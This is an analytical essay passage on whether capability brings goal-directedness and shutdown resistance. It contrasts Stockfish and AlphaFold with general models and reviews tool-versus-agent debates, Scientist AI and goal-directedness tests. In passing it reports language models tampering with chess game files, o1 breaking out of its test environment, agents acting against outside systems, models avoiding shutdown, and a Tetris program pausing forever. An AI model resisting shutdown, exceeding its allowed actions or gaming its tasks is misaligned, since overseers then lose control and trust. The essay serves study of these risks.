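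Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the person's request. When someone asks an agent to shut down, the agent learns that the person expects something bad to happen if it continues, and an agent that cares about bad outcomes may then prefer to stop. It may also care about respecting what people ask, as Thorstad's dog does when it drops food it found on a walk because he tells it to. The objection is reasonable for an agent that understands requests and has several goals, but it would not apply to Omohundro's robot, which cares only about chess and could not learn from a person's alarm whether its next move is good.

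The same goes for another of Thorstad's objections, that agents have many goals and rarely sacrifice all the others for one. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. A chess engine comes about as close as any real system to having a single goal, so competing values can't explain why it doesn't resist being switched off.

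Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers winning to losing in a ten-minute game and in an hour-long one, but has no preference between the ten minutes and the hour. This is different from valuing them equally. An agent that valued them equally would prefer the longer history if it contained one extra win, which would give it a reason to resist being switched off. If the agent simply has no preference, the extra win makes no difference. Clark acknowledges that an agent with such gaps in its preferences falls outside his argument that goals give reasons to resist human control.

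Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents along these lines in small grid worlds where they collect coins. The agents learned to choose almost at random between longer and shorter runs, while collecting coins efficiently within each. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, and only the longer run gives it time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but the neutral one does so only about half the time and so collects fewer coins on average. The loss grows with the number of coins available in the extra time.

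Stockfish has no preference about how long it runs, and the lack of one doesn't weaken its play. It scores a quick mate higher than a slow one, but that concerns the number of moves in a game, not how long the program stays on. Users decide when to start it and how much time to give it, so it never has to decide how long to run. An agent managing a long project might well have to, which is why Thornley's problem is harder than anything that arises in designing a chess engine.

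Decision theory also gives some reason to doubt the general claim. According to Clark, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly selected basic desires and found some bias towards keeping those desires and keeping options open, but none towards survival. Clark replies that an early shutdown by definition makes success less likely for any goal that takes time to achieve, whatever is true of randomly selected goals. Both can be right, since Clark's reply explains why Omohundro's robot would count shutdown as a loss, while Gallow's result is a reason not to assume that agents in general would. Some language models have avoided shutdown in tests, though Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to support conclusions about catastrophic situations.

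### A search that uses up memory

The conditions above describe a system that avoids shutdown or takes resources because it has worked out that this would help. A system might also learn a habit that has these effects even though the system doesn't represent them. In 2018, commenters on Rohin Shah's post about expected utility debated whether a chess engine could learn such a habit.

One reader pointed out that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without ever killing other processes on a computer to get more resources for themselves. A theory of AI drives that could not explain this, he thought, was not very useful. He added that a tree search would never hit on such a strategy, though an evolutionary algorithm might. Another reader answered with a story about how a program like AlphaZero could do it by accident:

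1. The search tree grows until the computer runs out of memory, because nobody has set an effective limit.
2. The operating system frees some memory by killing a program, and happens to kill a different one.
3. The search can now use the freed memory to examine more positions, so the engine plays better for the rest of the game.
4. Training reinforces whatever led to the better result, so the network learns to favour broad searches early in the game.

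The network would never represent other programs. The reader compared this to a known case in which evolved programs played a form of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved to win by making moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory representing the board and crashed.

The first reader replied that the story supported his view, because it depended on details of memory management that no theorem about goal-directed systems would lead a programmer to examine. A programmer who did think of them could cap the program's memory. He called "goal-directed" a leaky abstraction, a programmer's term for a simplified description that leaves out details that later turn out to matter. In his view, an hour with the source code was worth five hours of philosophy. A third participant thought the missing details were instead a reason for caution, since people might wrongly feel safe with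 powerful processes that do not look like dangerous agents.

The memory story is possible, but it would not have worked in AlphaZero's actual training because DeepMind fixed the search at 800 simulations per move in the training games. Freeing memory would not have allowed more search, so better results could not have reinforced the habit. The reader who told the story also conceded that AlphaZero's network might not distinguish the benefit from noise, and that a variant whose network directly controlled the growth of the search tree would be more likely to learn the trick. The story applies even less to Stockfish, because the user sets the size of its main table in advance and its search needs little other memory.

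Even so, the example shows that a chess engine does more than output moves. It also uses memory, processing time and electricity, which affects the rest of the computer. These side effects could become a strategy only if they improved the engine's results and training reinforced whatever produced them. Engineers can check for both conditions. This is easy for a chess engine with fixed limits and harder for a system that decides how much computing to use.

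### Pausing Tetris to avoid losing

Tom Murphy's 2013 Nintendo program is a better example than any chess engine of a simple search finding a way to avoid the end of a game. The program first examined a recording of a person playing and looked for numbers in the console's memory that tended to go up, such as the score or the position in a level. It then tried sequences of button presses on a simulated console and chose those that raised these numbers. This worked fairly well in Super Mario Bros. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, paused only when the next piece was about to end the game, and never resumed.

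Murphy's program meets versions of all four conditions, with the end of the game in place of shutdown. Its simulation included the end of the game, which made the numbers worse. The pause button was among its possible outputs, and the search tried it. The program didn't need to understand Tetris or have a general wish to continue, and it was much weaker at Tetris than Stockfish is at chess. Whether a program avoids an ending seems to depend more on the outcomes and actions its search covers than on how capable it is.

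The result was also the opposite of what Omohundro predicted for his robot. A program designed to win as many games as possible has a reason to keep playing, but one designed only to avoid losing can succeed by never playing again. Switching off the console while Tetris was paused would not have made the outcome any worse by the program's objective, which measured only the simulated game. A chess program rewarded only for not losing might likewise never start a game, and it would have no reason to resist being switched off.

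### What fear would require

None of these arguments depends on the system feeling fear. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the usual case for expecting AI to seek power does not assume that it will be conscious or have humanlike desires. Omohundro's robot would protect its switch because it calculated that doing so would better serve its goal, and we could describe all its reasoning without saying that it felt anything.

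Self-protection alone therefore does not establish fear, which can occur without it. An airline passenger in bad turbulence may be terrified but sit still because there is nothing useful to do.

Scientists who look for signs of feeling in animals face a similar problem. A reflex can move an animal away from harm without the animal feeling anything, so they look for more flexible responses. For example, hermit crabs that receive small electric shocks inside their shells leave a poor shell more readily than a good one, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the value of the shell. Other signs include tending a wound, learning to avoid a place where an injury happened, and behaving differently after a painkiller. No single sign is decisive, but several together are stronger evidence that the animal feels pain.

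Tests that look for trade-offs or injury-tending in animals work badly for chess engines. Stockfish constantly weighs losses against gains and will give up a queen for a strong enough attack, but everything it weighs is on the board. It has no injury to tend and no state of its own that it tries to protect. Scientists can reasonably ask why evolution would have produced such flexible behaviour in an animal, but we already know that Stockfish makes trade-offs because programmers designed it to.

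Patrick Butlin and other researchers have proposed looking at how an AI system works as well as what it does. They list the features that leading scientific theories of consciousness treat as important, then check which of those features a system has. One theory requires a central workspace with limited capacity that makes information available to many specialised processes. Others stress feedback within perception, or a system's ability to monitor how reliable its own representations are. Some researchers would add having a body and pursuing goals through learned behaviour.

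On a generous reading, AlphaFold 2 has more of these features than Stockfish does. It feeds its output back into the network, and it estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is. Few people would conclude that AlphaFold is conscious, and the theories were not written with such simple versions in mind. But the comparison shows that signs of experience need not accompany signs of a goal, since AlphaFold arguably has more of the listed features even though Stockfish has the better claim to a goal.

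Fear of being switched off would also require the system to represent that threat, because fear is usually about something. A mouse can fear an owl without understanding death, but it has to detect the owl. A chess engine has no representation of being off. Even if a theory of consciousness implied that a drop in the engine's score was unpleasant for it, the unpleasantness would be about a weak king or a lost rook, not the off switch.

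## Whether wider capability brings agency with it

The dispute is over what a system with much wider abilities than Stockfish would be like. Hardly anyone on either side thinks Stockfish itself is dangerous. Soares argues that success at long tasks is linked to wanting. If he is right, general systems will want things as they get better at such tasks. Others think a system could know a great deal about the world and still only answer questions. Evidence from chess engines alone can't settle this, because they differ from general systems in what they know, what their training rewarded and what they can output.

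### Google Maps as a model for general AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI for assuming that very capable AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, whose title uses MIRI's old name, reproduces his argument. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the user the best one. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such programs tools and counted the chess engine Rybka among them.

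In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given their data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software. He considered it a category error to say that a tool wants anything, because its instructions don't include bringing about the result it has calculated.

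Stockfish runs the same search whether it is analysing a finished game or playing against someone. In analysis, it prints a move, a score and an expected line, and the person decides what to make of them. During a game, the chess interface puts the engine's move on the board. Karnofsky can therefore call the analysis program a tool, and Soares can say that the program playing the game wants to win, without disagreeing about any fact. But if the two differ only by a few lines of code in the interface, anyone who has a tool can easily make an agent from it. Several readers raised this problem when they discussed Karnofsky's argument on LessWrong.

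People had also told Karnofsky that general AI would come from a program that rewrote its own code, and that such a program would be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Another objection was that a tool would have to act to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. He thought that people who built agents to get ahead of their rivals would be too reckless to use MIRI's safety theories anyway, so the remedy would have to be security measures. That may be right, but it does not show that tools would outcompete agents.

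### What a general adviser would have to do

In a passage Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to learn and pick out a good answer from a vast number of bad ones. Karnofsky found this vague. Stockfish also has to decide which branches to search first, but a few rules of thumb are enough for that.

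Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky contains a better argument, about showing results to the user. A full explanation of why Deep Blue recommended a pawn move would be a tree of billions of lines of play. If a general system recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no one could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as predicted. The system would have to choose a short explanation, and it could choose well only by predicting what the user would come to believe. Its outputs would then include statements selected for their effect on a person's mind. If its designers had chosen the wrong target for that effect, such as how pleased the user was, the best-scoring explanation might be misleading.

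Biologists cannot follow AlphaFold's calculations, but they can look at its confidence scores and test an important prediction in the laboratory. This works because a protein structure, unlike a plan for ending a recession, is easy to state and possible to check.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the calculating step would stay simple in a general system. Mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years to establish that some positions of a Rubik's Cube take twenty moves and to find a method that never needs more. A system that could do better on problems like this would have to do original research and write new programs. He allowed that a tool of this kind might turn out to be the best design, but argued that building a safe one would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. This is weaker than saying that breadth brings agency, but it does identify a requirement that comes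 with breadth. A general adviser has to model and influence people in a way that a chess engine does not.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, argues that a general tool might recommend putting itself in charge if a user asks for the best plan that uses only the resources they control. The AI is one of those resources and may be unusually good at carrying out plans, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge. The tool could recommend this without wanting power or anything else. Stockfish could never do so because it considers only chess moves. The danger here comes from the range of plans the system considers and from a user who accepts its advice.

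### What happened to the human partner in chess

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools will lose out to agents even if people know how to build both. Gwern gives an economic reason and a technical one.

The economic reason is that people are slow. If a person's checking takes up a share *h* of the total time, and the machine's part of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

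$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

Gwern applies Amdahl's law to a trading program in which human oversight accounts for half of the delay. Speeding up the program can never make the whole process more than twice as fast. In chess, suppose an engine finds a move in one second and a grandmaster spends nine seconds checking it. Making the engine ten times faster shortens the process from 10 seconds to 9.1, while removing the grandmaster instead shortens it to 1 second.

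In advanced chess, each player works with an engine. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later the engines did most of the playing, but people still contributed a good deal by choosing among the moves that several engines suggested, and they no longer had to be grandmasters to do it. According to Gwern, by around 2007 the human partners' mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People's remaining job was mainly to prepare openings.

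This is good evidence that people stop checking a machine's decisions once their checks no longer help, but not that the machine acquires new goals when they stop. A chess engine that plays without a human partner searches the same tree as before, and its outputs are still chess moves. But removing the person from a general system could matter a great deal, because that person was the only check on a very wide range of outputs before they affected the world.

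### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern argues on technical grounds that systems that choose their own actions will also be better at prediction. A medical trial that can stop early, for example, often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed size, and a learning program can concentrate on the examples it finds hardest. In an invented example, a chemist has 1,000 doses of a drug in increasing order, knows that the largest one works, and wants to find the smallest that does. If each experiment can depend on the last, the chemist can find it in ten experiments by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. If the chemist has to choose all the experiments in advance, finding it with certainty takes 999.

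AlphaZero fits this argument well. It produced its own training games, which gave it better opposition and more relevant positions as it improved. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions and do as well as the tool, and sometimes acting will help. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough experience to know when acting is useless.

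The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it does not establish which one a company can build first or trust more. Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's selection of which parts of its input to concentrate on. This technique is called attention, and AlphaFold 2 uses it throughout. In that sense, capability probably does bring agency, but AlphaFold already has some, and the conclusion is not very alarming. The chemist's method of halving the range is also a series of chosen actions, and a program of about ten lines could carry it out.

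Chess also shows that a network that never chose its data can benefit from another system's exploration. Stockfish's evaluation network learned from Leela's scores, and Leela learned from its own games. Similarly, a general system might learn what agents have discovered without being trained to act itself. Another reply to Gwern is that prediction from a huge body of existing data turns computing power into ability so efficiently that even an agent may get most of its intelligence from a predictor inside it.

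### Wide abilities without one wide agent

A system may not need to be a single agent with its own goals to have wide capability. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that researchers have usually pictured superintelligence as a rational agent pursuing a utility function. He points out that this picture began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposes instead a comprehensive collection of AI services, which would be general because of the range of services it contained. AlphaFold and a chess engine could both be among them. A 2026 proposal for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" also favours specialised systems.

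In a later statement quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler says he takes the importance of worries about agents for granted, so he was not claiming that nobody would build them. The services model is therefore better as an answer to the claim that general capability *requires* a single agent than as a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the forecast. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to their book, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as engineers train them to be more effective, whether or not the engineers want this. It adds that companies are deliberately trying to build agents because customers ask for them.

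Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, wrote in 2020 that "agency" is too coarse a word for this debate. He divided goal-directed agency into six traits that a system can have to varying degrees. The table applies these traits to the two narrow systems. Ngo did not rate either system, so the entries are based on how the programs work.

| Ngo's trait | What it means | Stockfish | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|---|
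| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | No | No |
| Planning | Considering many sequences of actions, including long ones | Yes, of chess moves | No |
| Consequentialism | Choosing plans by the value of their outcomes | Yes | No |
| Scale | Sensitivity to effects that are distant in space or time | Only to the end of the game | No |
| Coherence | Working as a whole towards the plan it judges best | Yes | No plan to work towards |
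| Flexibility | Changing plans as circumstances change | Yes, on the board | No |

Stockfish lacks self-awareness and scale. A wider system might acquire both, since it could learn that it exists and that its actions have effects years later. But Ngo thinks breadth alone would not guarantee even self-awareness. A model that learned only from abstract descriptions of the world might understand physics or language extremely well and have no representation of itself. He compares such systems to the human visual system, which does much useful processing without being very goal-directed itself.

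Ngo mainly argues that these traits are abilities that training has to develop, and that they probably won't appear unless something selects for them. People find it hard to imagine understanding without wanting because their ancestors survived by acting on what they understood. Ngo also gives reasons to expect this selection to happen. If developers train a system in a complicated world full of competitors, it will do better by planning further ahead and adapting faster. And the broader the job, the more useful it is to have a system that can find its own way of doing it.

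He expects a system's goals to widen as its concepts do. Evolution never favoured people for caring about events centuries away, but some people now devote their lives to the distant future because they can think about it and apply old concerns to it. A chess engine has no concepts outside chess to which its goal could extend. This argument somewhat supports the view that a narrow system may not stay harmless as its knowledge grows, though an analogy with human history is not strong evidence about how trained networks generalise.

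### A predictor designed to have no goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building AI that has broad capabilities but no goals. They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, meaning what a system is able to do in the world. They think an AI system could escape human control catastrophically only if it had all three. They count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Karnofsky judged Rybka differently, but they would presumably agree with him that it is harmless, since it has hardly any affordances.

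A classifier trained in the standard way is not goal-directed on this account. Suppose the evidence gives a compound a 30% chance of being toxic, and the classifier reports a probability *q*. Standard training gives it an average score of

$$0.3\ln q+0.7\ln(1-q)$$

which is highest when *q* is 0.3. The evidence alone determines the best report. Now suppose that the developers count every toxic compound twice. The first coefficient becomes 0.6, and the best report rises to 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. Bengio and colleagues say that this second classifier has a preference, because someone had to choose to favour one class and could have chosen the other.

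Bengio and colleagues want to build a very general version of the first classifier, called Scientist AI. One part would generate explanations of the available data and weigh them by simplicity and fit. The other would take a question and a possible answer and return the probability that the answer is true. It would keep no memory or aims from one question to the next. Its training objective would have a single best solution, so a fully trained system would have no room to choose an answer for the sake of its effects. More computing power should bring it closer to that solution, whereas Bengio and colleagues think more computing power tends to make agents more dangerous.

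A predictor can still influence what it predicts, and this problem grows as it predicts a wider range of things. AlphaFold's predictions don't change how proteins fold, but an election forecast may change how people vote. If a candidate has a 55% chance of winning and the system says so, the system's average penalty (the negative of the score above) is 0.69. If it instead announced a 90% chance, and this discouraged the other side so much that the chance really became 90%, the penalty would be only 0.33. Rewarding forecasts for matching later events would therefore train the system to make events more predictable. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues want a training objective that does not depend on how the system's answers affect the world. They also suggest asking for probabilities in an imagined world where the system does not exist or has no effect.

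Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and reporting what happened. A chess interface does much the same when it plays the moves Stockfish recommends, but Scientist AI's answers could cover a far wider range of actions. They would use more copies of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, and they say laws would also be necessary. Scientist AI is still a research plan, so the case for it is theoretical. If it works, it would show that broad knowledge does not need goals, but not that the two stay separate once people can use that knowledge freely.

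Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe a similar division from the opposite direction. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and their subject is how AI might progress from human level to superintelligence. They rule out AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo as superintelligent because each is superhuman in only one domain. To make "general" more exact, they refer to a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's authors, proposed in 2007:

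$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here *V* is the expected reward of a policy π in an environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. This measure defines intelligence as success at earning reward by acting. It therefore links general capability to goal pursuit by definition, so it cannot be evidence that the two occur together in practice.

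Their account of how to build such a system is more informative. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score, predicts what will happen by weighing every computable hypothesis, then plans the actions that should earn the most reward. No computer can run it, but it can serve as a guide. Genewein and colleagues suggest training a very large predictor on a very broad range of data, which is roughly how developers begin building language models, and then adding planning and decision-making. They cite theoretical work indicating that the predictor could provide most of what such a system needs. This suggests that the system's breadth could come mainly from a part that pursues no goals. They leave open how far training by reward teaches current models to make decisions internally, without a separate planner.

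### Abilities that language models leave unused

If breadth reliably brought goal-directedness, general models should make full use of what they can do when someone gives them a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether they do. Other behavioural measures give a low score to a system that tries hard and fails for lack of skill. Everitt and colleagues compare a model with what it could have achieved:

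$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

The first term in the numerator is the model's average result, and π<sub>0</sub> is a policy that acts at random. Π<sub>c</sub> contains the policies available to a system with the model's abilities, so the maximum is the best result those abilities allow. A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

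The tests used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. The sensible approach is to measure every block many times and average the results. For an 8-centimetre block, averaging sixteen measurements reduces the typical error from 0.8 centimetres to 0.2.

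Everitt and colleagues tested how well each model could measure by asking it separately for the height of a single block and recording its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks it judged tallest. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If the simulated builder averaged 17.2 centimetres and the model 16.4 (invented figures), the model's gain over random choice would be 1.4 centimetres and the builder's 2.2, so the model would score 1.4/2.2, or about 0.64.

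Another task gave the model the height of each block and asked it to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal in height as possible. A third also required the model to build the towers, while the program replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind thirty times in each setting.

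None of the models clearly made full use of its abilities on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when the whole task was to find the block's height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though it wrote that it should probably take more measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a goal-directedness score of 1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified set of towers but no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build, so they scored lower.

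The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, and this order mostly held in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" somewhat improved its results on the measuring task, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

This is the most direct evidence here that capability and goal-directedness can vary separately. Unless a user lowers its skill setting, Stockfish would presumably score close to 1 at chess, because it runs its full search on every move in the time allowed. So a very narrow program can use its full ability to pursue its one goal, while a model that can discuss almost any subject fails to measure a block again.

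The low scores may have causes other than a lack of motivation. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model might have sacrificed accuracy for brevity. Or it may have been unable to judge how much effort a task needs, which a test of single steps would not detect. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the results of their own actions. Newer models may score higher, but we would still have to find out whether wider knowledge or more training on long tasks caused the improvement.

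### Winning at chess through a computer

Chess allows a comparison between a narrow system and a general one with the same nominal goal. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models to win at chess through a computer and found that some tampered with the game instead of playing it out. No version of Stockfish does this, although Stockfish is much better at chess. Other models have also gone beyond the task their developers had in mind. *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions that OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The research organisation METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation had acted against outside systems the month before.

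We can't tell from a chess engine's behaviour whether it wants to win by any means or cares only about the board, but we can tell from the behaviour of a language model with access to the game's files. If the model changes the position in its own favour, it is not treating legal moves as the only way to win. It may have read its instructions as allowing this, but its goal would still differ from Stockfish's.

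A language model using a computer differs from Stockfish in too many ways for us to conclude that general intelligence explains their different behavior. The language model can draw on information about files and operating systems as well as chess, and its developers have usually trained it to complete many kinds of tasks. It can also issue commands, whereas Stockfish can only output a move. To separate these factors, researchers would have to vary one and hold the others fixed.

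| Factor to test | Keep the same | Compare |
|---|---|---|
| Action space | The model and its instructions | Only legal moves allowed, against full use of the computer |
| Training | The model's general knowledge and its access to the computer | A model trained only to predict text, against a copy also rewarded for completing tasks |
| Breadth | The available commands and the reward for winning | A network that knows only the game and those commands, against a general language model |

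The result of the first comparison is partly obvious, because a model that can output only legal moves cannot edit a file, even if it is inclined to. The MIRI staff member gives this as the reason chess engines are safe, and it applies equally to a general model under the same restriction. The more interesting question is how often the model tampers when it can, since a model that is able to tamper may not do so.

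The effect of training is harder to isolate. Bengio and colleagues say that a model trained only to predict human text has no goal of its own, but that instructions can make it write what a person with a given goal would write. Such a model might tamper because people in its training data sometimes cheat at games. If a copy of the model that had also been rewarded for completing tasks tampered much more often, that would be evidence that the reward had taught it to pursue results by whatever means worked. The choice of tasks would also matter, because rewarding a model for passing tests without checking how it passed them could teach it to tamper.

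The third comparison might show that tampering does not require breadth. Suppose a network like AlphaZero's had one additional output, a command that removes the opponent's queen, and that its training counted the resulting wins. It would try the command by chance, win more often, and soon use it in every game, without any concept of cheating. Murphy's Tetris program found the pause button in much the same way. A general model, by contrast, could discover such a command in a situation its training never included, because it has already learned what files are and what editing them does. Breadth would then give a system more ways to pursue a goal, including ones its developers neither rewarded nor thought to block.

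Researchers could run the same comparisons with a shutdown command in place of the chess files. A general model can read that someone is about to stop it and may have a command that would prevent this, so it could meet two of the conditions for resisting shutdown that Stockfish fails. But even a model that knows all about its own off switch may not do everything it could, like the models that measured each block only once.
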